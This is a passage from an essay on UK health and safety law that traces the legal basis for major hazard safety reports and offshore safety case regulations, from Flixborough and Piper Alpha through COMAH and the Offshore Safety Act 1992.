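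Section 1(2) therefore gives weak protection against a minister who believes new rules will be safe enough. It probably does not protect the current safety case regulations at all, because it covers only standards set by the older laws, and ministers made these regulations under the 1974 Act.

A challenge based on the general purposes could be stronger. In the printing press case, the Court of Appeal said that ministers could not use section 15 to protect an employer's property. But the purposes are so broad that almost any serious safety rule will serve at least one of them. No court appears to have quashed regulations made under section 15.

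Failure to consult is probably the best ground for a challenge. In the same case, the Court of Appeal noted that recitals normally mention consultation when the Act requires it before the power is used. The lack of any mention here was one sign that the minister had not used section 15. But the companies did not argue that a failure to consult would make the regulations invalid, so the court did not decide the point.

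The High Court decided a similar question under a different Act in *ASLEF v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2023). The case concerned a ban on agencies supplying workers to cover for strikers. The government had consulted on lifting the ban in 2015, and dropped the idea in 2016 after most respondents opposed it. In June 2022, with rail strikes under way, it decided to lift the ban without consulting again. The new regulations took effect on 21 July. The train drivers' union ASLEF and other unions sued, and the court held that the minister had not properly consulted. It quashed the regulations even though both Houses of Parliament had approved them.

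A minister who made section 15 regulations without consulting HSE would probably lose a similar case. The defence would be stronger if the minister had consulted HSE but no trade union, because section 50 lets the minister choose which other bodies to consult. A court might still decide that no reasonable minister would leave out workers' representatives when changing the rules on workers' safety.

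### The objection to wide powers

In November 2021, two House of Lords committees published parallel reports on the growing use of regulations. *Democracy Denied?*, by the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, examined the powers that Bills give to ministers. *Government by Diktat*, by the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, covered the regulations that ministers then make. Both committees concluded that power had shifted too far from Parliament to the government.

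Parliament gives regulations much less attention than Bills, and they sometimes become law without debate. Members cannot amend them, so an MP who likes most of a set of regulations but thinks one clause is dangerous has to accept or reject the whole set. Ministers have little reason to compromise because, as both committees observed, Parliament very rarely rejects regulations. When the committees reported, the Commons had not annulled an instrument since October 1979 and the Lords had not done so since February 2000, although ministers lay hundreds of instruments under the negative procedure in a typical year.

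The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee argued that a Bill should contain "the principal aspects of policy" and leave only the details to regulations. By that standard, the 1974 Act leaves out a great deal. The ban on running an oil platform without an accepted safety case is a major policy, because it can stop production and breaking it is a crime. But ministers introduced the ban by regulations, so Parliament never debated it as a clause in the 1974 Act and no MP could propose an amendment to it.

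The committee accepted that Henry VIII powers are sometimes justified, but objected to ministers taking them "just in case". It also wanted a presumption that both Houses must approve regulations that use them. The 1974 Act does not meet this standard. Ministers can use section 15(3)(a) to repeal older safety Acts, and have used it to change the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Section 82 generally requires only the negative procedure, so ministers can repeal part of an Act without a vote in either House.

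The committee was even more worried about regulations that delegate law-making power, and about guidance that works like law but often escapes parliamentary scrutiny. MPs had raised similar complaints about mining decades earlier. In the 1993 debate, Dobson objected that HSE could exempt a mine from any or all of the regulations without asking Parliament. Cryer had complained that MPs were about to debate other mining regulations without being able to see the related code of practice (Hansard, 1989). Safety cases move rule-making further from Parliament, which has no part in approving the detailed procedures that bind a platform.

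The pandemic made the limits of Parliament's control over regulations much more visible. In a Lords debate (Hansard, 2022), one speaker complained that ministers had made more than 100 sets of Covid regulations that became law before members of either House saw them. Ministers made these under public health powers, not the 1974 Act. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee traced the concern about such limited control back to an inquiry in 1932.

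The argument continued after the 2021 reports. Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site, reported that the scrutiny committee's next report, *What next?*, again criticised government practices that limited scrutiny, as well as poor information about the effects of legislation. When the Lords debated the two 2021 reports in January 2023, Lord Blencathra called them "unprecedented" (Hansard, 2023). Ministers still use the negative procedure for major safety rules, including the 2026 regulations that extended safety cases to carbon storage and offshore hydrogen.

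### How well the 1974 Act answers the objection

The Robens committee defended wide powers partly because Parliament lacked the time to examine detailed rules. *Democracy Denied?* rejected the argument that Parliament cannot act quickly, citing Parliament's response to Brexit and the pandemic. But *Government by Diktat* admitted that closer scrutiny would require more resources. MPs sometimes have the necessary expertise. Several who spoke in the 1993 debate had worked underground for 20 years or more, and could explain from experience how an electrician or fitter had used the old rules to stop unsafe work.

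A better defence is that the 1974 Act does much more than give ministers powers. Its stated purposes limit what ministers can do, and an oil company would still owe its workers the general duties even if ministers abolished safety cases. Parliament decided the main principle itself, but it left ministers the important question of whether a company must prove its case before it starts work.

The power to alter Acts is also narrower than the phrase "Henry VIII power" suggests. Parliament granted it because it wanted ministers to replace most of the laws covered, and even section 80 does not apply to unrelated statutes. This is a good answer to the complaint that the power is too broad, but it does not explain why ministers should be able to repeal part of an Act without a vote.

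Supporters can also point out that an expert body proposes the regulations and that consultation is compulsory. The mines regulations went through five years of consultation, far longer than most Bills spend in Parliament. The unions had many chances to find faults and suggest changes, but no power to insist on those changes. Consultation can improve regulations and expose weak arguments, but it cannot replace a vote by people who can amend the text.

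### What would stop a determined minister

A minister who wanted to abolish safety cases for oil platforms would have to consult HSE, ONR and other appropriate bodies while the decision was still open, and consider their answers properly. The courts would probably enforce this duty. The minister could then go ahead even if HSE still objected.

The regulations would also have to serve one of the general purposes. If the minister's only stated reason was to save oil companies money, a court might well quash the regulations. The minister could instead argue that simpler rules would protect workers just as well, and the mines case suggests that judges would be reluctant to disagree.

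The other safeguards are mostly custom. The law does not require HSE's agreement, a consultation open to the public, consensus between employers and unions, or a debate before the regulations take effect. Breaking these customs would still harm a minister politically. Forsyth relied on HSC's support throughout the 1993 debate, and said he would not have laid the regulations without its clear view that they were designed to improve safety. A minister who overruled HSE could not use that defence, and might lose the votes of MPs such as Alexander.

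A government with a secure majority could expect to defeat a motion to annul regulations in the Commons. It would have less control over the Lords, where it may not have a majority. Section 82 allows the Lords to annul regulations without the agreement of the Commons, but peers have almost never used that power.

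## Chemical plants and other major hazard sites onshore

The first safety case rules under the 1974 Act applied to chemical plants and other onshore sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Parliament did not need to pass another Act, because the original purposes of the 1974 Act already covered the workers, the neighbours and the substances. Ministers later also relied on a power to implement European law, mainly so that the rules could protect the environment. They lost that power when Britain left the European Union, which has made the environmental parts of the rules harder to change.

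### From Flixborough to the 1984 regulations

On 1 June 1974, a temporary pipe failed at the Flixborough chemical works in Lincolnshire, releasing a cloud of flammable vapour that exploded. The explosion destroyed the plant, killed 28 workers and caused extensive damage outside the site, according to *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, a 1992 conference paper by Barrell, the head of HSE's offshore division.

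The Bill that became the 1974 Act was already before Parliament, so Flixborough did not prompt it. But the explosion gave the new HSC an urgent problem. HSC set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which published three reports between 1976 and 1984. The committee wanted the authorities to identify the most dangerous sites and make companies control the hazards. It also wanted planners to limit building nearby in case those controls failed.

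To identify hazardous sites, the Notification of Installations Handling Hazardous Substances Regulations 1982 required anyone who kept more than a set amount of a listed substance to notify HSE, but they did not have to show that the site was safe. Schedule 3 to the 1974 Act expressly allows regulations to require notification, so this was a routine use of the power. A lack of legal authority therefore cannot explain why the regulations came eight years after the Flixborough explosion.

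In 1976, an accident at Seveso in Italy released dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. The European Community responded in 1982 with the Seveso Directive, which required every member state to control major accident hazards through its own legislation. Britain did so with the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH).

Peter Bottomley, an employment minister, described the new rules in a written answer on the day they went before Parliament (Hansard, 1984). They mainly affected larger chemical and petrochemical sites. Companies had to send HSE details of their activities and "a written report, or safety case". They also had to prepare an emergency plan for each site and tell people living nearby what to do in an accident, while county authorities had to plan for the effects outside the site. HSE had to pass reports of major accidents to the European Commission so that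 other countries could learn from them.

Ministers were therefore using the term "safety case" for chemical plants more than three years before the Piper Alpha fire. But the 1984 regulations required less of companies than modern safety case rules do. Barrell noted that they only required companies to give certain information, whereas the planned offshore rules would require companies to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate.

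The 1984 regulations did not cover everything in the 1982 directive. Ministers extended them to more industrial activities ten years later, in *The Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 1994*. The explanatory note gives the purpose as implementing the directive "in full".

### Why the original purposes were enough

An accident like Flixborough falls within three of the four purposes listed in section 1 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. The first is to protect people at work, and the explosion killed workers. The section also covers risks to other people from work activities, and the explosion damaged property outside the site and could easily have killed people there. Section 1(1)(c) covers "controlling the keeping and use" of highly flammable substances, and the vapour came from a highly flammable liquid.

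The purpose concerning dangerous substances is wider than the other two in that it does not mention people at work or risks arising from their activities. A minister could therefore regulate a tank of liquefied gas because of its contents, without having to show that a particular group of people was in danger. Parliament gave the subject some prominence by mentioning the control of dangerous substances in both the Act's long title and the heading of Part I.

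The Act applied throughout Great Britain from the start, so it already covered these sites. Section 15 limits regulations by their purpose and does not list the kinds of people they may bind, so ministers could require a county council to write an emergency plan even though the council did not run the plant. By contrast, Parliament had to add to the Act's purposes before ministers could make the offshore and railway rules.

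Ministers also used the 1974 Act's power to change older Acts. When they replaced the 1984 regulations in 1999, they amended the Petroleum (Consolidation) Act 1928 so that its controls did not apply to sites covered by the new rules. The Robens committee had found the old petroleum laws hard to revise, but ministers could now make this change without a Bill.

### The European power and harm to the environment

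Section 2(2) of the European Communities Act 1972 allowed ministers to make regulations to carry out Britain's obligations under European law. A minister first had to be designated for the subject. The regulations did not have to serve any of the purposes in the 1974 Act.

The recital of *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* lists this power before those in the 1974 Act. The regulations, known as COMAH, implemented a second Seveso directive, and the current *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* implement a third. Neither set covers the directives' land-use planning requirements. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* explains that changes to planning legislation deal with those.

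The European power mattered most for protecting the environment. The 2015 regulations define a major accident as an event, such as a fire or large emission, that leads to serious danger to "human health or the environment". If firefighters' water washed chemicals from a burning pesticide warehouse into a river and killed the fish, this could be a major accident even if nobody was at risk.

The 1974 Act gives uncertain support for rules about an accident that harms only wildlife. Its purposes of protecting workers and other people do not cover fish. Its former purpose on emissions covered only the air and no longer exists. The best argument would rest on section 1(1)(c), which allows control of dangerous substances without specifying whom or what the control must protect. However, in the printing press case, the Court of Appeal described the Act's purposes as concerning health, safety and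 welfare. A court might also decide that a substance harmful only to wildlife is not "dangerous" within the meaning of the Act.

Ministers dealt with this doubt for some substances in the *Application to Environmentally Hazardous Substances* regulations of 1996, which they made under the European Communities Act. The regulations provided that the dangerous substances in section 1(1)(c) included substances dangerous to the environment, "whether or not" the Act already covered them. The change took effect the day after ministers laid the regulations before Parliament.

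The 1996 regulations made this change "for the purposes only" of carrying out three directives, two on transporting dangerous goods by road and rail and one on petrol vapour. The list did not include the Seveso Directive. Regulations of the same name made in 2002 replaced the 1996 set, and ministers later added more transport directives and the European rules on labelling chemicals, but never a Seveso directive.

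The 1996 change therefore does not provide a legal base for COMAH's rules on harm to the environment. Ministers probably saw no need to include Seveso, because they could use the European power directly whenever they revised the major hazard rules. That choice was reasonable while the power existed, but it left COMAH with a weaker base in the 1974 Act than the transport rules had.

Regulation 27(1) of the 2015 regulations applies the enforcement provisions of the 1974 Act to COMAH as if COMAH were health and safety regulations, "to the extent they would not otherwise do so". Those words would be unnecessary if section 15 authorised every clause, so the drafters seem to have known that the two powers differed in scope. An inspector can therefore serve an improvement notice over a threat to a river without first working out which Act authorised the rule.

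Prosecutions also rely on the 1974 Act. *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, an Environment Agency policy paper updated in April 2026, lists a breach of COMAH as an offence under section 33(1)(c). But COMAH sets its own maximum penalties. In England and Wales, a magistrates' court can impose up to three months in prison, which was the most that the European Communities Act allowed for a new offence tried there. The Crown Court can impose up to two years.

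COMAH's hazard categories depend on a European regulation on the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals, known as CLP. The recital to the 2015 regulations also cited the European power in the 1972 Act so that references to parts of CLP would include later amendments. If scientists found that a solvent was more toxic than they had thought, its new classification could bring a site under COMAH without an amendment to COMAH.

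### Who must write a safety report and what it must show

HSE counts more than 1,600 major hazard installations in its business plan for 2025 to 2026. Whether COMAH applies to a site, and how strictly, depends on the type and quantity of the substances there. Each substance or hazard category has a lower and a higher threshold. A site that reaches only the lower threshold is a "lower tier establishment", and one that reaches the higher threshold is an "upper tier establishment". The regulations exclude Ministry of Defence sites, radiation hazards, offshore oil and gas production and most mining.

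Every operator in either tier must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. On its face, this is stricter than the general duties in the 1974 Act, because it does not add "so far as is reasonably practicable". The operator must also be able to demonstrate to the authority that it has taken those measures. It must notify the authority about the site, write a major accident prevention policy and run a management system to carry it out.

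Only upper tier operators must write a safety report. Britton, an HSE official, explained shortly before the 1999 regulations that the report would be central to them, in *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports*. Under the 2015 regulations, it must demonstrate that:

- the prevention policy and management system are in operation
- the operator has identified the major accident hazards and possible accidents, and has taken the necessary measures against them
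- the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the plant are adequately safe and reliable
- the operator has an emergency plan for the site, with enough information for the local authority to plan for the area outside

The report must also give the authority enough information to decide where new developments can go. For example, nobody could properly judge a proposal for a school next to a chlorine store without knowing how far the gas might spread.

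The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner after a major accident or a relevant discovery about safety. It must also review the report before any change to the plant that could significantly affect the hazards. The operator and the local authority must each test their own emergency plan at least every three years.

A fire at one plant may spread to another next door, a danger that a single company could not assess alone. The authority must identify groups of sites where this "domino effect" is possible. The operators must then exchange information and take account of each other's sites in their reports.

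### What the authority does with the report

HSE examines safety reports jointly with an environmental regulator, which in England is the Environment Agency. HSE normally leads on people's safety and the Environment Agency on environmental protection, according to the Environment Agency's paper. The Office for Nuclear Regulation takes HSE's place at nuclear sites.

The operator of a new upper tier plant must send a report before construction and again before operation, although it need not repeat information that is still valid. It must not start either stage until it receives the authority's conclusions. A similar rule applies to changes that alter the dangerous substances on site. The authority must reply "within a reasonable period", but has no fixed deadline.

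This resembles the ban on running an oil platform without an accepted safety case, but the operator of a chemical plant has to wait only for the authority's conclusions, and the regulations do not require these to be favourable. If the authority finds that the report underestimates how far a toxic cloud would travel, but does not consider the precautions seriously deficient, it can tell the operator to correct the mistake, and the plant can open in the meantime. Offshore, the regulator could withhold acceptance until the company had corrected it.

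To keep a chemical plant closed, the authority must serve a notice and give its reasons. Regulation 23 requires this if the operator's measures to prevent or limit major accidents are "seriously deficient", and allows it if the operator has failed to send a required report or other information on time. The operator can appeal to an employment tribunal. In practice, this means the regulator has to justify closing a plant, unlike offshore, where an oil company has to make a case for opening its platform.

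The authority has other ways to deal with a weak report. It can serve an improvement notice, and it can prosecute an operator that cannot demonstrate that it has taken all necessary measures. It must also inspect sites under a planned programme, whether or not it has received a report. If an operator seriously fails to act on an inspection's findings, the authority must take that into account when it considers closure. Inspectors could probably catch most dangerous sites with these powers, but only if they have the time to use them.

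Barrell defended formal acceptance in 1992 by arguing that it would be inconsistent to make an operator demonstrate safety and then neither accept nor reject its case. He thought this objection did not apply to the 1984 rules for chemical plants, because the reports they required only gave information. It does now apply to COMAH, which requires a demonstration but no acceptance. Ministers probably left out acceptance because the directive they were implementing did not require it.

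Barrell's other argument still distinguishes the two industries. Offshore workers are isolated and exposed, so they are exceptionally vulnerable if an accident escalates, and acceptance gives them extra assurance. This is a good reason to be strict with oil platforms, but a weaker reason to be more lenient with chemical plants, which may have thousands of people living nearby.

### Changing the rules without the European power

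Ministers could no longer use section 2(2) once the Brexit transition period ended on 31 December 2020. COMAH remained in force because the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 preserved regulations of this kind. This preserved law has been called "assimilated law" since January 2024, as HSE explained in its 2025 consultation on chemicals.

Ministers can still use section 15 to change the parts of COMAH that protect people. In 2021, the government closed Public Health England, which COMAH required operators and local authorities to consult about emergency plans. HSE consulted on the resulting changes under the usual procedure in its *Consultation on proposed minor administrative changes to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*.

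The environmental parts of COMAH are harder to amend. A minister who wanted stricter rules on substances that harm only wildlife would have to rely on the uncertain reading of section 1(1)(c) or find a power in environmental legislation. A minister who wanted weaker rules would face the same doubt. COMAH often covers "human health and the environment" in a single sentence, so it would be hard to change one part of a duty without changing the other.

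Section 14 of the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023 offered a temporary solution by letting ministers replace preserved European rules with others that had "the same or similar objectives". In its response to the chemicals consultation, HSE (2026) took this to mean that standards could not fall. Ministers also could not use the powers to increase the overall burden of regulation, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out in *Make your views known on the future of biocides CLP and PIC*. The section 14 power expired on 23 June 2026, but a narrower power in the same Act, to update rules in response to changes in technology or scientific understanding, has no expiry date.

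Ministers used section 14 shortly before it expired to make *The Chemicals (Health and Safety) (Amendment, Consequential and Transitional Provision) Regulations 2026*. These changed the preserved regimes for classifying and labelling chemicals, for biocides such as disinfectants, and for trade in hazardous chemicals, but did not amend COMAH.

The Lords debate on the regulations in April 2026 showed the drawbacks of relying on a temporary power. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer who had proposed rejecting the regulations, said that the expiring powers were the only way to change the three regimes by secondary legislation (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Sherlock, the minister, explained that the limit on burdens had prevented the government from adding six new European hazard classes, which it intended to add through separate legislation by June 2027. HSE had already warned that some of its more ambitious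 proposals would need a Bill.

COMAH is easier to tighten because most of it also has a base in the 1974 Act. Ministers can strengthen its rules on explosions or toxic gas at any time, even if this increases the burden on companies. They also face less scrutiny, because a change to COMAH under section 15 would normally need only the negative procedure, whereas both Houses had to approve the 2026 chemicals regulations in advance.

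The 2026 regulations may still affect which sites COMAH covers, because they introduced a new procedure for classifying chemicals. HSE assesses a proposal and makes a recommendation, and the Secretary of State has three months to decide. HSE then updates the official list. A new classification could therefore put a site over a COMAH threshold without new regulations or any step in Parliament.

COMAH also requires HSE to review after five years whether the regulations have met their objectives. HSE surveyed site operators, emergency planners and emergency responders for this review in *COMAH 2015 post-implementation review (PIR)*. A review can recommend changes, but the minister still needs a legal power to make them.

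Ministers could probably introduce formal acceptance for chemical plants under the 1974 Act alone, using the same provisions that support the offshore and railway bans. They could require HSE to be satisfied that a plant was safe for workers and neighbours before it opened. They might need a new Act to make opening also depend on whether the plant was safe for the environment, such as a nearby river.

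## Offshore installations, pipelines and gas

Before ministers made the offshore safety case rules, the Offshore Safety Act 1992 widened the purposes of the 1974 Act and let regulations replace the older offshore safety laws. Ministers could probably have introduced a basic safety case duty without the 1992 Act, but the regulations they made went further and relied on it. The 1992 Act also gave ministers more power over gas supplies and pipelines on land.

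### The law before Piper Alpha

The main offshore safety law, the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971, resulted from the inquiry into an earlier disaster, the collapse of the exploration rig Sea Gem. According to Barrell, the Act gave each installation a manager with powers and responsibilities like those of a ship's master. Ministers added regulations on subjects such as construction, emergency procedures, and health and welfare.

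The 1974 Act was extended to the North Sea under section 84(3), which allows an Order in Council, drafted by ministers and formally approved by the monarch, to apply the Act outside Great Britain. An Order changes where the Act applies, but not the purposes for which ministers can make regulations. The Act evidently covered Piper Alpha in 1988. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1992), the Labour MP Frank Doran criticised the Lord Advocate, who is responsible for prosecutions in Scotland, for not using it to prosecute anyone over the disaster. A new Order was made in 1989, the year after the disaster.

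Oil companies also had safety duties under the exploration and production licences granted by the Energy Secretary, whose department did most of the safety inspections. Tony Blair, then Labour's employment spokesman, told the Commons that the Department of Energy had been "close to the producer interest". More than ten years earlier, two trade union members of the official Burgoyne committee had called in a minority report for HSE to take over offshore safety.

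### Piper Alpha and the Cullen Report

On the evening of 6 July 1988, operators on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump that was out of service for maintenance. They did not know that its safety valve was missing, or that the plate covering the gap was not leak-tight. Condensate, a light and flammable liquid, escaped and exploded. The operators should have learned of the unfinished maintenance through the platform's work permit system, but it seems nobody had properly told them. A second explosion followed about 20 minutes later. The disaster killed 165 of the 226 people on the platform and two crew members of a rescue boat.

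Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted them all. He described the Department of Energy's inspections of the platform as "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a safety test.

Lord Cullen wanted HSE to take over offshore safety, and every operator to submit a safety case for HSE to accept. He also wanted new "goal-setting" regulations to replace the detailed offshore rules. A goal-setting rule might require a company to protect its crew from fire but let it decide where to put the fire walls. Michael Howard, the Employment Secretary, told MPs that Lord Cullen had wanted many of the changes to be made by regulations instead of an Act.

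The first change, the transfer of day-to-day regulation to HSE, did not need legislation. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, told the Commons in March 1991 that the government could make the transfer by administrative action (Hansard, 1991). HSE took over on 1 April. For the next year, Barrell explained, it enforced the offshore laws under an agency agreement with the Employment Department because it had no statutory power to enforce them itself.

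### What the Offshore Safety Act changed

Section 1 of the *Offshore Safety Act 1992* added four general purposes to the 1974 Act:

- to secure the safety, health and welfare of people on offshore installations or working on pipelines
- to secure the safety of the installations themselves and prevent accidents on or near them
- to secure the proper construction and safe operation of pipelines and prevent damage to them
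- to secure the safe dismantling, removal and disposal of installations and pipelines

The first of these largely overlaps with the original purposes, which already protected workers and anyone else their work put at risk. The other three are a bigger change because they protect structures as well as people. As the Court of Appeal later said in the printing press case, the original purposes did not allow ministers to protect an employer's property. Before 1992, a rule to stop an empty platform collapsing could therefore have been challenged, unless the minister could show that the collapse might hurt someone.

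Section 1 also made the older offshore laws "existing statutory provisions", as if Parliament had listed them in Schedule 1 to the 1974 Act. These laws were the 1971 Act, parts of the 1975 and 1987 petroleum Acts, and the regulations and orders made under those Acts. HSE could now enforce these laws in its own right, and ministers could use section 15 to repeal or modify them.

If an old Act contained a power that the 1974 Act lacked, repealing it could have created a gap. Section 1(2)(b) prevents this by allowing section 15 regulations to do anything that regulations under the old Acts could have done.

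Section 3 separated licensing from safety by allowing the Energy Secretary to exercise licensing powers "without regard to safety considerations", leaving safety to HSC and HSE. Howard promised MPs that this change would not take effect until the safety case regulations were in place, and it came into force on 30 November 1993. Section 3 also ended a rule in section 84(5) of the 1974 Act that had stopped inspectors from prosecuting offences committed outside Great Britain.

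Section 4 increased penalties for all workplaces, including those onshore. The maximum fine in a magistrates' court for breaching the main general duties rose from £2,000 to £20,000. In the Lords debate on the Bill (Hansard, 1991), the employment minister Viscount Ullswater said that the average fine in HSE's cases had been only £732 in 1989–90. Section 4 also allowed future offshore regulations to carry up to two years in prison. Some of the old offshore offences carried that penalty, and ministers wanted to keep it when they replaced the old rules.

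Lord McCarthy, a Labour peer, complained that the Bill left out Lord Cullen's recommendation to protect safety representatives from victimisation. Workers had told the inquiry that people who raised safety concerns could lose their jobs. Ullswater replied that this was a matter for employment law and that the Bill was an enabling measure about safety. Hansard's *Offshore Safety Bill* records McCarthy's response: "God did not decide that it should be an enabling Bill; the Government decided." That March, Parliament passed a separate Act, the Offshore Safety (Protection against Victimisation) Act 1992, which made it unfair to dismiss offshore workers for acting as safety representatives.

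### Whether the safety case duty needed the new Act

Ministers presented the Offshore Safety Act as a step towards reforming the existing offshore laws, not as the legal base for safety cases. Ullswater told the Lords that the two legislative tasks were to introduce safety cases and to reform the existing offshore laws, and that the Bill would "pave the way for the second". Howard told MPs the same. Barrell thought the Act mattered to HSE because it completed the transfer of enforcement powers and provided a legal base for replacing the old laws.

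Ullswater's answer to another of McCarthy's questions also suggests that ministers already had the power to require safety cases. According to Hansard (1991), McCarthy asked whether the employer's general duty in section 2 of the 1974 Act applied offshore, and Ullswater answered that it already did, under the 1989 Order. Section 15 probably applied as well, since a later Order, made in 2013, extends sections 1 to 59 of the Act together. If so, ministers could have used it to make regulations to protect offshore workers, as long as the regulations expressly covered installations outside Great Britain. They had already used the Act's original purposes to require safety reports from chemical plants.

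*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* defined a major accident to include "any event involving major damage to the structure of the installation", whether or not it endangered anyone. They also required a separate safety case before a company abandoned a fixed platform. The new purposes, which concerned the safety of installations and their dismantling, clearly covered these rules, whereas the original purposes would have covered them only as far as they protected people.

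The regulations also amended the 1989 rules on offshore safety representatives, which ministers had made under the 1971 Act. Ullswater told the Lords he did not believe ministers could use the 1974 Act to change those rules until the Bill became law. They could have used the 1971 Act in the meantime, but only by making separate regulations or combining powers from both Acts.

Enforcement would also have been weaker without the new Act, because HSE's inspectors could not have prosecuted an oil company in the English courts for running a North Sea platform without an accepted safety case. That limit would have mattered less in Scotland, where the Lord Advocate is responsible for public prosecutions.

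The 2005 and 2015 offshore regulations cite section 1(2) of the *Offshore Safety Act 1992*, which is the power to replace older laws. The four new purposes are in section 1(1). A minister replacing old rules would cite section 1(2) even if the safety case duty did not need it, so these recitals do not show whether the duty needed it.

Ministers probably needed the Act to make the regulations they wrote, but not to impose a simpler duty to show that workers were safe. They had little reason to try the simpler duty first, because the Bill had support from all sides and became law less than four months after its first main debate, well before the safety case regulations were ready.

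### From consultation to compliance

HSC kept closely to its planned timetable. *U.K. Spells Out Timetable for Safety Rules*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reported that HSC's chairman, John Cullen (not the judge), predicted the rules would be in place in autumn 1992 and in force by late spring 1993. They would affect 272 fixed and mobile installations.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1990 | Lord Cullen's report |
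| 1 April 1991 | HSE takes over offshore safety |
| February 1992 | HSC publishes draft safety case regulations for consultation |
| 6 March 1992 | The Offshore Safety Act becomes law |
| 1 May 1992 | Consultation closes |
| 16 November 1992 | The minister makes the regulations |
| 31 May 1993 | Most of the regulations come into force |
| 30 November 1993 | Deadline for existing installations to submit safety cases |

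*The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* were in force by the end of May 1993, except for the duty to notify HSE of work on wells, which began in November 1995. Companies had to prepare safety cases for several stages in an installation's life, including its design, operation and abandonment. They also needed one when two installations worked together in a way that could endanger people on either.

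Barrell told the Oil & Gas Journal in *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* that HSE had received well over 200 safety cases by the deadline. HSE then had a two-year transitional period to assess them, which Barrell stressed was not a grace period for companies that submitted their cases late.

### The dispute over acceptance

The consultation drew more than 100 responses, from oil companies, contractors, unions, consultants and academic bodies. Some respondents objected that formal acceptance by HSE went further than the rules for chemical plants. Barrell replied that the critics had misunderstood Lord Cullen, whose recommendations explicitly required HSE to accept each safety case.

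That was a good answer to anyone who claimed to support the Cullen Report in full, as the industry did, but it was not evidence that acceptance would make platforms safer. To argue that it would, Barrell relied on the logic of requiring a demonstration and the vulnerability of offshore workers.

Acceptance could also have made it less clear who was responsible for safety. After an explosion, a company might point out that HSE had approved its precautions. The regulations reduced this risk by defining acceptance as HSE's judgement of the company's argument, not a guarantee that the platform was safe. Pape (1992), in a paper for the same conference as Barrell's, stated that acceptance did not reduce the operator's responsibility. Howard gave MPs a similar assurance.

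The industry also disputed what HSE should demand before it accepted a safety case. Lord Cullen had recommended a temporary safe refuge, where workers could shelter while they waited to escape. Some companies argued that HSE's draft standards suited large platforms like Piper Alpha but not small or usually unstaffed ones. HSE agreed that the refuge should depend on the installation, but it rejected letting companies negotiate every standard case by case. Others thought HSE put too much weight on numerical estimates of risk. Barrell answered that calculations should support engineering judgement and could not replace it.

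Acceptance gave HSE much more work, because its staff had to judge each case individually. Blair warned that such a system would need enough people and money to run properly. The offshore division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, and HSE aimed for about 400 by April 1994. Recruitment was difficult because oil companies wanted many of the same specialists.

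HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* found evidence that risk had fallen substantially, and workers said they felt more confident about safety. Companies had spent an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, at the lower end of HSE's forecast. But HSE was evaluating its own regime. Its findings also cover safety cases as a whole, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from HSE's acceptance of the safety cases and how much from the analysis that companies had to do anyway.

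### Replacing the old offshore rules

Ministers soon began to use their power under the Offshore Safety Act to change older laws, including Acts of Parliament, by regulations. *The Offshore Safety (Repeals and Modifications) Regulations 1993* took effect in August 1993. Among other changes, they amended the Petroleum Act 1987 so that a vessel could enter the safety zone around an installation with HSE's consent.

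Three larger sets of regulations followed. The *Offshore Installations and Pipeline Works (Management and Administration) Regulations 1995* governed how companies ran their installations. The *Offshore Installations (Prevention of Fire and Explosion, and Emergency Response) Regulations 1995* covered the hazards that destroyed Piper Alpha. The *Offshore Installations and Wells (Design and Construction, etc.) Regulations 1996* covered the structure of installations and the safety of wells. Ullswater had expected the reforms to take three to five years, so the programme was roughly on time.

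These regulations set standards for every installation, while the safety case showed how a particular company would control its risks. If a safety case proposed an inadequate way of fighting fires, HSE could therefore cite a separate legal duty rather than rely only on its view of the document.

The 1996 regulations also helped to implement a European directive on drilling. According to their *Explanatory Note*, they did this partly by adding to the information that safety cases had to contain. The only Act named in their recital was the 1974 Act, which shows that ministers could sometimes implement European safety law without the special power in the European Communities Act.

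The safety case rules no longer depend on the 1971 Act for their basic terms. The 1992 regulations relied on that Act to define an offshore installation, but the current rules use the definition in the 1995 management regulations.

### The 2005 and 2015 safety case regulations

The 1992 safety case regulations lasted until April 2006, when *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced them. Under the old rules, a company had to demonstrate that it had reduced major hazard risks as far as was reasonably practicable. Under the new rules, CMS Cameron McKenna's *New safety case regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry* explains, it had to show that it had identified and evaluated those risks and would comply with the relevant safety laws. The law firm thought the standard was the same in practice, except where another law required more.

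The 2005 regulations also gave oil companies a new right to appeal to the Secretary of State if HSE refused to accept their safety cases. This gave companies some protection against an unreasonable regulator, but it also meant that a politician could have the final say on a technical judgement.

In 2015, ministers replaced these rules again to implement a European directive on offshore oil and gas. The new regulations cover the territorial sea and the parts of the continental shelf that Britain has designated, while the 2005 regulations still apply to installations in internal waters, such as estuaries. The 2015 regulations made HSE and the Secretary of State jointly responsible for accepting safety cases, because the rules now covered environmental damage as well as safety.

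*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* narrowed the part of the definition of a major accident that deals with structural damage. Major damage to a platform now counts as a major accident only if it causes, or could well cause, death or serious injury. But companies must treat a normally unattended platform as if people were on board. This definition fits the original purposes of the 1974 Act better than the 1992 definition did, although the rule on unattended platforms might still need the purposes added in 1992 as its legal basis.

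### Gas supplies and pipelines

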